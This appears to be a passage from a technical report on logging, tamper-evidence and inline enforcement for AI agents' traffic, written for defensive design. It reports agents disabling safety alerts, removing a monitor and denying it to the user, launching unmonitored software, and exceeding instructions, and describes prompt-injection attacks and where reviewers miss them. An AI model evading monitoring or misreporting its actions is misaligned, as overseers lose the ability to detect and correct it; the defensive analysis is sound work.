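Publishing one value per batch leaves long gaps when an agent isn't busy. The support agent handles about 400 tickets a day at ten messages each, which makes 4,000 records, or 40 batches of 100. The published values would be 36 minutes apart on average, and in between an attacker could rewrite recent records without contradicting anything outside the company. Publishing at fixed intervals would be better. One value a minute would cost about $3.30 a day at the same fees.

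Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They say an auditor or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust it. A company could even email its auditor one hash every hour. A blockchain becomes worthwhile when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed on who would hold the hashes. The researchers based this comparison on argument and did not test it.

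If the company loses the message text, an outside hash still proves that some record existed, but not what it contained.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

A hash chain exposes changes to old records, but it doesn't help if the agent stops the recorder from making new ones. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened monitoring during routine programming work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both.

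One agent had instructions not to post messages in the workplace chat while it searched there. It interpreted this as also covering automatic safety alerts and had them switched off. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings. The other agent was copying part of a program from a reference version and removed the monitor to match it. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched new software with monitoring switched off.

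OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring or don't understand why it matters. The answer makes little difference to the design of a recorder, because the same permissions protect the recorder from both hostile and overeager agents. Instructions offer weaker protection. Another agent had already told the agent that removed the monitor never to disable it.

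The table shows which recorders would probably have survived, assuming the agent had no permission to change recorders outside the program it was working on.

| Recorder | Agent silences the alerts | Agent removes the monitor from a program | Agent launches new software without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor inside the program | Keeps recording | Stops | Never starts |
| Hooks on the host | Keep recording | Keep recording | Record only if the new software runs on a machine with working hooks |
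| Gateway log | Keeps recording | Keeps recording if the program still has to use the gateway | Records if the network blocks every other route |
| Packet mirror | Keeps recording | Keeps recording, mostly ciphertext | Records if the mirroring rules cover the new machine |
| Model provider's copy | Keeps recording | Keeps recording | Records model traffic, if the provider retains it |

On AWS, a mirror session copies traffic from one network interface, so if an agent starts a new machine, that machine's traffic isn't copied until someone adds a session for it. A company can avoid this gap by having the system that creates machines add the session automatically, and by denying the agent permission to change that system.

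The silenced alerts show that a surviving copy is not enough. If nobody reads the records until something goes wrong, they help the investigation but not the response. The list of people who receive alerts therefore needs the same protection as the records. The company can also plant a harmless test case every day and have a separate system raise an alarm if no alert arrives. That would detect a silenced monitor within a day, whatever the cause.

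A protected copy would also have been valuable after the monitor's removal. At that point, the agent's denial was the user's only account of what had happened, but a copy of the model traffic would have included the edit.

OpenAI has updated the automatic reviewer that its internal coding agents must use, so that the reviewer detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring works for every type of workload, and to stop workloads that fall short. The reviewer adds protection but can make mistakes. Removing the agent's permission to change the recorder is more dependable because it doesn't rely on recognising a bad change.

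To keep the copy as an audit trail, an ordinary company should store it in a separate cloud account that has different administrators and uses credentials no agent can use. The capture point needs permission to add records but not to read, change or delete them. If the company's coding agents maintain its infrastructure, people should approve any change to the recorder.

### What the EU AI Act requires

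The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that answers billing questions would probably not be high-risk.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent to screen its own job applicants could be both.

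| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

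Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

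For other systems, the Act does not say which data to record, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* points out. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore satisfy the article with logs that an outsider cannot verify.

Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifically mentions data-protection law. Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses nearly the same words for deployers.

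The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

Mirrored traffic could help a company meet these duties but probably can't replace the system's own logging, since Article 12 requires the system itself to be capable of logging. A deployer also shouldn't rely on conversations stored at a model provider, because OpenAI and Google usually delete these well before six months have passed. To use them as its logs, a deployer would have to export them in time.

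Outside the EU, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it creates no legal duty to keep records.

### The copy as a liability

An audit trail of agents' traffic may be the most sensitive database a company has. A copy of the support run contains the customer's record, and a coding agent's traffic can contain source code and passwords. Employees may tell an agent about an illness or a conflict with a manager. The audit trail puts all this in one place, so a thief could collect it by breaking into one system instead of several.

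In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

Stored conversations can also become evidence in someone else's lawsuit. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. A business that keeps all its agent conversations for years should expect opposing lawyers to ask for them.

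The EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Investigating a past attack may require storing the text of tool calls for only some agents and some months, and a dashboard that counts the calls doesn't require storing their text at all. The company can keep connection records and hashes for longer than message bodies, and tool requests for longer than employees' conversations. In the support run, for example, messages 3, 4, 7 and 8 show what the agent did to the company's systems without including the rest of its exchange with the model.

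Telling employees before copying their conversations with agents is a sensible minimum in Europe, even for agents outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer who was dismissed after his employer read private messages he had sent from a work account. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. In Germany, a works council usually has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

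Interception law also protects people outside the company. US federal law generally permits a party to a conversation to record it, but California and some other states require everyone's consent for confidential communications. If a vendor runs the mirror, a customer might argue that an outsider is listening to her conversation with the company. Courts in California have disagreed about when such a vendor counts as an eavesdropper rather than the company's recording device. Before switching on a mirror, a company should get legal advice for each place where its employees and customers live.

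Few people in the company need to read whole conversations. Most analysts can start with times, tool names and destinations, then ask a second person to approve access if they need the text of a particular session. The store should also log who reads what, and keep that log where the store's administrators can't edit it. If a hosted language model reviews the sessions, its provider receives the same sensitive text, so the company has to include that provider in its privacy assessment.

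Agent Flight Recorder can let an auditor read selected records without seeing the rest. It encrypts the content of each record with a separate key, and its hash chain covers only basic details and a hash of the content. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those records, and can check them against the published value.

The same design lets the company erase content by destroying keys, without breaking the chain. But erasing one customer's data is awkward, because the recorder derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch. If the company deletes only the record's key, anyone with the batch key can recreate it. Destroying the batch key would also erase the other 99 records, unless the company encrypted them again first. The batch key itself comes from a master secret, so the company would also have to make sure nobody could derive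 it again. Using an independent random key for each customer or session would avoid the problem, but the company would have more keys to manage.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still identify someone. Hashes can also reveal what a deleted message said. If the message was short and predictable, such as a date of birth, someone could hash every likely value until one matched. Adding a random value to each message before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the message.

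### What redaction removes

Redaction software finds names, card numbers, e-mail addresses and similar data in text and replaces them with placeholders. If it runs before the copy is stored, anyone who steals the copy gets much less. Redacting only when someone reads the text lets an authorised investigator see the original, but the store still contains everything.

Credentials are the easy case, because the collector can replace each key with an identifier before storing anything. It will miss some keys, especially those an agent has encoded or split across messages, so the store still needs protection.

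Personal data is harder to handle because it may be what the investigation is about. Suppose the hidden instruction in the customer's ticket makes the agent e-mail her record to an outside address. If the collector replaces every address with "[EMAIL]" and every customer's details with "[PERSONAL DATA]", message 7 looks the same whether the agent wrote to the customer or to an attacker. The log still has full coverage because it includes the e-mail. But if an auditor needs the recipient, the body and the mail tool's result, only the result survives, so the entry's fidelity falls to one third.

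Consistent pseudonyms preserve more information. The collector can run each address through a keyed hash, so that the same address always becomes the same code. An analyst can then see that the recipient's code differs from the customer's and that no agent has written to that recipient before. If the company later learns an attacker's address, someone with the key can compute its code and search for it. From the codes alone, the analyst can't contact an unknown recipient or judge whether an address imitates a partner's. Anyone who steals the key can check whether a guessed address appears in the log, so the company has to store the key separately.

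If software redacts a record after the recorder has added its hash to the chain, the text no longer matches the hash and looks tampered with. Hashing the redacted version avoids this, but then the chain can't prove what the original contained. A company can instead hash the original, store it encrypted for a limited time, and give analysts a redacted copy, but it bears the risk of holding the original until it deletes it.

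Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules. They suggest selective recording, controlled disclosure and redaction, but don't establish which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. A company can test a redaction policy before adopting it by staging the hidden-instruction attack, redacting the recording, and giving it to an investigator who doesn't know what happened. If the investigator can't tell that the e-mail went to the wrong person, the policy removes too much for that agent.

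## Mirroring compared with inline enforcement

A tamper-evident copy can prove that the support agent e-mailed a customer's record to a stranger, but the stranger still has the record. Preventing the leak requires holding the e-mail until it passes a check. That check takes time, sometimes stops legitimate work and can break, so a company has to decide which actions are worth checking before they go through.

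### The four places for an inline check

| Position | Messages in the support run | What a check here can prevent | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1, 5, 9 | Hostile or confidential text reaching the model | Anything an earlier tool call did |
| After the model | 2, 6, 10 | A harmful tool call or answer reaching the agent | Keeping the prompt from the provider |
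| Before a tool runs | 3, 7 | The action itself | Keeping hostile text from the model |
| After a tool returns | 4, 8 | Hostile text or secrets in the result reaching the model | The tool's effects |

TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, documents all four positions. A check that rewrites the prompt, such as one that removes card numbers, finishes before the gateway sends the prompt to the model. A check that only inspects the prompt runs while the model is working, and the gateway cancels the model request if the check fails. Inspecting this way adds no delay to a harmless request, but it is unsuitable for keeping confidential data inside the company because the prompt has already reached the provider. Cloudflare's gateway can hold the prompt instead. Liao writes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that a prompt it blocks never reaches the model.

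Checking a reply is harder when the model streams it, because the check may need the full text while the agent receives only fragments. Products deal with this in different ways:

- The plug-in in Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, written for an open-source gateway, holds the entire reply, sends it to a scanning service, and releases it only if it passes.
- The plug-in in Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy* scans one segment at a time. It can't recall segments it has already sent, and it may miss a sentence split between two of them.
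- Cisco's proxy applies only simple text patterns during the stream and inspects the complete reply at the end.
- TrueFoundry skips its reply checks if the model streams.

Holding a reply matters more to a person watching a chat window than to an agent, which can't run a tool call until the arguments are complete. Incomplete scanning is the bigger problem for agents. The APISIX plug-in, for example, doesn't send tool-call arguments to the scanning service, so it would release message 6 unscanned if the message contained only the call to e-mail the record.

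A check before the tool runs is the last chance to prevent the action. TrueFoundry's gateway runs the tool only if all of these checks pass. A check after the tool returns can still withhold the result from the model, which helps when a web page or ticket contains a hidden instruction.

Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents* shows how the positions complement each other. In a demonstration for Datadog, a user asked an agent to summarise a software issue whose text contained a hidden instruction to fetch a stored password. Datadog's checks flagged the issue text when a tool returned it, the call to fetch the password before it ran, and the final answer containing the password. Matsuzaki had switched blocking off to see how far the attack would go. With blocking on, the first check would have stopped it. This was a single staged attack on the vendor's own product, so it illustrates the positions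 but doesn't establish how often the checks work.

The argument for mirroring over inline checks is that a mirror adds no delay, can't cause an outage if it fails, doesn't stop any work when it raises a false alarm, and can analyze whole sessions for as long as necessary.

### How much delay a check adds

The delay depends mostly on whether the check uses a language model. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed fixed rules that search prompts for sensitive text. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested a small classifier that scans tool results on an ordinary processor, and *VIGIL* (2026) used a logic solver to compare an agent's actions with written rules. In *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a language model judges each step. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also uses a language model, but only for critical system calls that a coding agent's tools make.

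| Check | Measured delay | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Topology Mutation*: fixed rules | 0.24 milliseconds per call | Measured with a simulated model |
| *AgentRedBench*: small classifier | 39 milliseconds per tool result | |
| *VIGIL*: logic solver | 0.27 seconds, plus about 4 seconds for a model call whose result can be reused | |
| *StepGuard*: language model | 0.6 seconds per tool call | 7% of total task time |
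| *SAFETY SENTRY*: language model that explains its verdict | 1.57 seconds per step | The agent's own step takes 3.75 seconds |
| Matsuzaki: Datadog's service | 1.5 to 2.2 seconds per check | Over 10 seconds for six checks |
| *AgentBouncer*: language model | 48 seconds per task | The task takes 60 seconds without it |

The tests used different agents, tasks and machines, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between rules and models is too large to be explained by those variations. No user would notice an extra quarter of a millisecond when the model takes several seconds to reply, but a coding agent that needs 108 seconds instead of 60 is noticeably slower. Avoiding delay is therefore a good reason to choose mirroring over having a language model check every action before it runs, but a poor reason to choose it over inline rules.

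Costs follow the same pattern. *AgentBouncer* made 7.8 model decisions per task and raised the cost by 38%. AgentSentinel, an older system that it tested, made 63.7 and raised the cost by 364%. The cost rises partly because an inline reviewer may reread the session at every step. In the 50-turn run described earlier, such a reviewer would process about 25 times as much text as one that reads the finished conversation once from the mirrored copy. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which narrows the cost gap.

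Developers can reduce computing overhead by running a lightweight check first. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes chatbot safeguards that, like OpenAI's layered monitoring, start with a probe. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this design lowered the safeguards' overhead from 23% to about 1%. A company can't put a probe inside a hosted model, but it can use the same two-step design by running a small classifier first at its own gateway.

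### When the check or the gateway fails

If the service behind an inline check stops responding, the gateway can either fail closed, which blocks the waiting message and stops the agent, or fail open, which lets the message through. Defenders of inline enforcement can answer the objection that an outage would stop the agent by setting the check to fail open. TrueFoundry calls this setting "Enforce But Ignore On Error" and describes it as the safest default.

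Letting actions through when an inline check fails is safest for uptime, but an attacker who can overload the scanning service, or write a message so long that the scan times out, could get a harmful action through unchecked. Whether to block or allow actions during a failure should depend on the action. If the checks break, a support agent's e-mails can wait an hour, but its customer lookups may as well continue.

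A company also needs to know the exceptions to these settings beforehand. By default, the APISIX plug-in blocks requests when it can't reach the scanning service, but it passes any request that it doesn't recognise as AI traffic. In observe mode, a bad verdict can't block a request, but an outage of the scanning service still can unless the operator changes a second setting.

Failing open doesn't help if the gateway itself goes down. LiteLLM (2026), which develops a widely used open-source gateway, has published reports on several such failures. In April, a brief database outage could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds, and the supervising system responded by killing it. In September, a bug made the gateway's memory grow with each retry. One customer lost service twice in three days, and thousands of requests failed. A company could give its agents a direct route to the model for such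 emergencies, but an attacker could use the same route to avoid the checks.

Neither failure was caused by a safety check, and a gateway that only logged traffic would have failed in the same way. The outages are therefore a reason to prefer packet mirroring and provider exports to gateways in general, but not a reason to prefer a gateway that only logs to one that enforces rules.

A gateway is also an attractive target because keys for many model providers accumulate there, as Williams notes in *AI Autopsy* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the standard source of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes and tried to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Customers who used the official container image were not affected. In August, a security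 firm linked an archive stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again on 21 October, and this time the malicious version also reached the container images. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports roughly 49,000 downloads, many of them probably automated. The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, and it searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys.

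A separate collector is also vulnerable to such attacks, and its database of conversations may be just as valuable to a thief. But a collector of mirrored packets doesn't need working keys to every model provider, and an attacker who takes it over can't alter what the agent sends. Inline checks can also put secrets in the logs. In March, LiteLLM found that certain custom checks had made it log API keys in plain text.

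### False alarms and missed actions

The most detailed published error rates for an inline check come from Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks the command instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about that action and makes the final decision.

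Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Invented thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, but had not mentioned overwriting the history.

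A false alarm in Claude Code usually does little harm because the agent learns why its action was blocked and tries another way. This is the best reply to the objection that inline checks stop legitimate work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If nobody is there, it ends the run, so an unattended agent can still lose a night's work. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than the 0.4% false alarm rate suggests, because an agent that retries in a similar way will probably get the same verdict.

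Other checks can appear far worse than Anthropic's because their false alarms are counted per run rather than per action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors based on formal rules that flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run of 87 actions has a 29% chance of at least one. A company that compares products needs to ask what each vendor counted and how many cases it tried. The classifier in *AgentRedBench* raised no false alarms on 110 harmless tool results, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%.

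Asking a person to approve each action is also an inline check, and probably a weaker one than many companies assume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the gap is wide, and the decline is what one would expect if people become less attentive as they review more requests.

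Anthropic also reports that serious unintended harm was more than twice as common in sessions with manual approval (6.3%) as in auto mode (2.4%). This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged.

An outside stress test gave a much less favourable result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which had 128 scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode lets an agent edit files in its own project without review, but it still missed 70% of the excessive actions that its reviewing model was supposed to judge. Another Claude model did the initial scoring, and people verified it.

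The 17% and 81% figures are compatible. Anthropic's 52 cases had each been refused by an employee or flagged later, so many were probably conspicuous. The stress test systematically varied details such as how many objects an action affected. The two results suggest that an inline model is good at recognising dangerous commands but unreliable at judging how much authority a user has given. A company that relies on an inline model therefore still needs a copy of the traffic to find what the model missed.

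### What a check can know when it has to decide

An inline check can use only what has happened in the session so far. When OpenAI's agent split a forbidden task into small steps, a check on the first step could not have taken the later steps into account. A reviewer of the mirrored traffic can use the complete session, other agents' sessions, and facts that emerged later, such as the discovery that a tool server was malicious.

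An inline check at the right step can still work without seeing what happens later. When the support agent tries to send message 7, the session already contains the hidden instruction, the customer's record and the stranger's address, which is enough information for a check there to stop the e-mail. Not seeing later events is a problem only when no single step is clearly the harmful one, or when the evidence is in another session.

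Inline checks often receive only part of the session so far. Matsuzaki explains that in Amazon's managed Bedrock agents, the customer's code receives only the arguments of the current tool call, not the conversation that led to it. Anthropic deliberately gives its reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the tools' results and the agent's explanations because a hostile web page or a persuasive agent could lead the model to a bad decision. The model therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it is trying to cancel. Someone analysing mirrored traffic can run one reviewer with the explanations and another without them, then investigate the cases where the two disagree.

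The advantage of time is real, then, but it applies to finding misconduct and not to preventing it.

### What only a check in the path can prevent

The case for inline enforcement is shorter. Some harm is immediate and irreversible, and only a check in the path can prevent it.

Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude Code, used by its own staff, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic selected this success itself, but it shows the kind of action where a report half an hour later would have been little help.

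Companies can reverse many of an agent's actions, but not all of them. Backups restore databases, and version control restores code, which is why Claude Code can edit project files without asking. A backup doesn't contain the last few hours of data, though, and it can't undo a disclosure. Once a stranger has read the customer's record, the company can only apologise and warn her.

Ordinary permissions already prevent much of this harm, and a company should start with them. If the support agent's account can only read the customer database, no hidden instruction can make it delete anything there. The database's permission check is a form of inline check, and it is the kind that adds the least overhead and is most predictable. It fails when the agent needs a permission that it can also misuse. For example, the support agent must be able to send e-mail, so another check has to examine the recipient.

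### The timing test

Mirroring limits harm only if the company detects and stops the agent before the harm is complete. Suppose harm accrues evenly over *H* hours and the company stops it after *D* hours. The share of the harm that it avoids is

1 − *D*/*H*,

or zero if *D* is greater than *H*. *D* includes the analysis, the time until someone reads the alert, and the time until the agent really stops. The table compares a company that manages all this in half an hour with one where an alert arrives at 5 p.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m.

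| How long the harm takes | Avoided if stopped after half an hour | Avoided if stopped after 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | None |
| 1 hour | 50% | None |
| 13 hours | 96% | None |
| 1 week | 99.7% | 90% |

OpenAI's response to the September escape suggests that responding within half an hour is possible, but few ordinary companies have the on-call staff to do so at night.

When an agent deletes a database, the command may finish within a minute, too quickly for mirroring to prevent any of the loss. A quick alert can still shorten the outage, and the mirrored copy of the command shows what to restore. If the agent deletes many databases one after another, an alert may help save the last ones.

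**Slow data theft.** An agent that leaks records at a steady rate for 13 hours is the best case for mirroring, but thieves rarely work evenly. If *F*(*t*) is the share of the harm done by time *t*, a company that stops the theft at time *D* avoids 1 − *F*(*D*) of the harm. A thief who takes the most valuable 80% of the data in the first 20 minutes leaves at most 20% of the harm to prevent after that. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Stopping it after half an hour would have avoided three quarters of the harm if the harm grew evenly over those two hours, but none of it if one outsider copied everything in the first minute.

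**A wrong payment** does all its harm at once, when the company loses the ability to reverse it. If the bank accepts cancellations for eight hours, a company that reacts within that time loses nothing, while one that takes nine hours loses the full amount. Mirroring is adequate for a mistaken refund to a regular customer, whom the company can charge again, but not for an instant transfer to a fraudster who withdraws the money.

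A company has some time to respond after its credentials are stolen, because the thief still has to use them. After the LiteLLM attack in October, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours. A company that noticed the theft and revoked its keys in half an hour would have disabled them about four hours before the attacker tried them. Williams reports that after the March attack, attackers began checking the stolen secrets in as little as 24 hours.

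The same attack shows what happens when detection doesn't lead to a response. It began with a master key that LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published on 27 May. They noticed the mistake quickly and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and the attacker used it on 10 October. *D* was more than four months.

The test so far assumes that both methods notice the harm. If an inline check catches a share *i* of harmful actions before they start, and a slower review of the copy catches a larger share *m*, mirroring prevents more harm when *m*(1 − *D*/*H*) is greater than *i*. That is the case when

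*H* > *D* / (1 − *i*/*m*).

If the inline check catches 83%, as in Anthropic's 52 cases, and the slower review of mirrored traffic catches 95% after half an hour, mirroring does better for harms that take more than about four hours, and the inline check does better for faster ones.

### Combining the two

A company can enforce rules inline on the few agent actions that are fast and irreversible, and mirror the rest. The support agent needs only one or two such rules. The mail tool could refuse any recipient whose address isn't on the ticket, and the billing tool could refuse a large refund without a valid approval number. Both are fixed rules that take milliseconds to check, and both should fail closed. Customer lookups need no inline check, because a lookup does little damage until the agent sends the result somewhere.

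Where a rule can't recognise the harmful cases, the company can delay the action instead. If the mail server holds each of the agent's e-mails for 20 minutes, an alert from the mirror can still cancel one before it is sent. This is technically inline enforcement, because the mail server delays the message in the path, but the analysis happens outside the path. Customers wait 20 minutes longer for every reply, so this approach suits e-mail better than live chat.

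**Testing rules on recorded traffic.** Before enforcing a rule, the company can test it on stored sessions. The support agent sends 400 e-mails a day, so 90 days of its traffic contains 36,000. If the recipient rule would have stopped 180 of them, someone can read all 180 in a day or two. They may find that most went to customers who had asked for the answer at a second address. The rule should then accept an address that the customer gave in the ticket, unless the request is part of an attack.

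*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* similarly uses replay to estimate what different blocking policies would have done with the same proposed actions. Because the agent in the recording continued as though nothing had blocked it, replay shows which action a rule would have stopped first, but not whether the agent would then have given up or found a safer or worse way to continue.

The next step is to run the rule on live traffic in observe mode. TrueFoundry recommends starting there, then blocking but failing open. Kong also suggests reviewing logged detections for false positives before switching blocking on. A company could forget that last step. Cisco's proxy, for example, is off until an administrator enables it and then starts in observe mode, so a company could install it, see its findings in the log, and wrongly believe that it is blocking what it detects.

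Software that analyses the mirrored copy can tell the company's identity system to cancel the agent's key. If the tools check the key on every call, the agent's next call then fails. Because this doesn't require waiting for a person, it may reduce the delay *D* from half an hour to a minute or less, which is fast enough to interrupt a theft but not to recall an e-mail. Some tools accept a temporary token until it expires, so an agent with a one-hour token could keep using them for up to an hour.

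Automatic revocation also gives up one of mirroring's advantages, since a false alarm stops the agent's run, or every run if they all share one key. A company can limit the damage by giving each run its own short-lived key and revoking automatically only on signals that are almost never wrong, such as an attempt to send the invented customer's record outside. A person should decide whether to revoke on weaker signals.

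CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, published an engineer's design in which a single nginx proxy both restricts and records all of an agent's outside traffic. The proxy lets the agent contact only approved websites and logs every request, and firewall rules drop any traffic that tries to go around it. The design is simple and doesn't depend on a language model. The engineer concedes that it can't tell whether an allowed request is harmful and that the proxy itself needs protection. As with any gateway, a company would also need to log message bodies and keep a packet mirror as a cross-check.

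| Option | Stops the first harmful action? | Delay to the agent | If the check breaks | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet mirroring | No | Usually negligible | Agent continues; the record has a gap | An analyst's time |
| Gateway log, analysed later | No | Small, from the gateway | Agent continues if only the analysis fails; stops if the gateway does | An analyst's time |
| Observe mode | No | Up to that of the full check, if the gateway waits for it | Depends on the failure setting | An analyst's time |
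| Inline rules | Yes, if a rule covers it | Milliseconds for simple rules | Stops the agent or lets everything through | A retry or a stopped run |
| Inline language model | Often; misses range from 6% to 81% in the tests of auto mode | About half a second to several seconds per check | Stops the agent or lets everything through | A retry or a stopped run |
| Approval by a person | Sometimes; 14% in Anthropic's study | Until the person answers | Agent waits | A delayed or refused action |
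| Mirroring with automatic revocation | No, but may stop the next one | Usually negligible | Agent continues | A stopped run, or several if they share a key |
| Rules on a few actions, mirroring for the rest | Yes, for those actions | Milliseconds on those actions | Those actions wait; the rest continue | A retry on those actions; otherwise an analyst's time |
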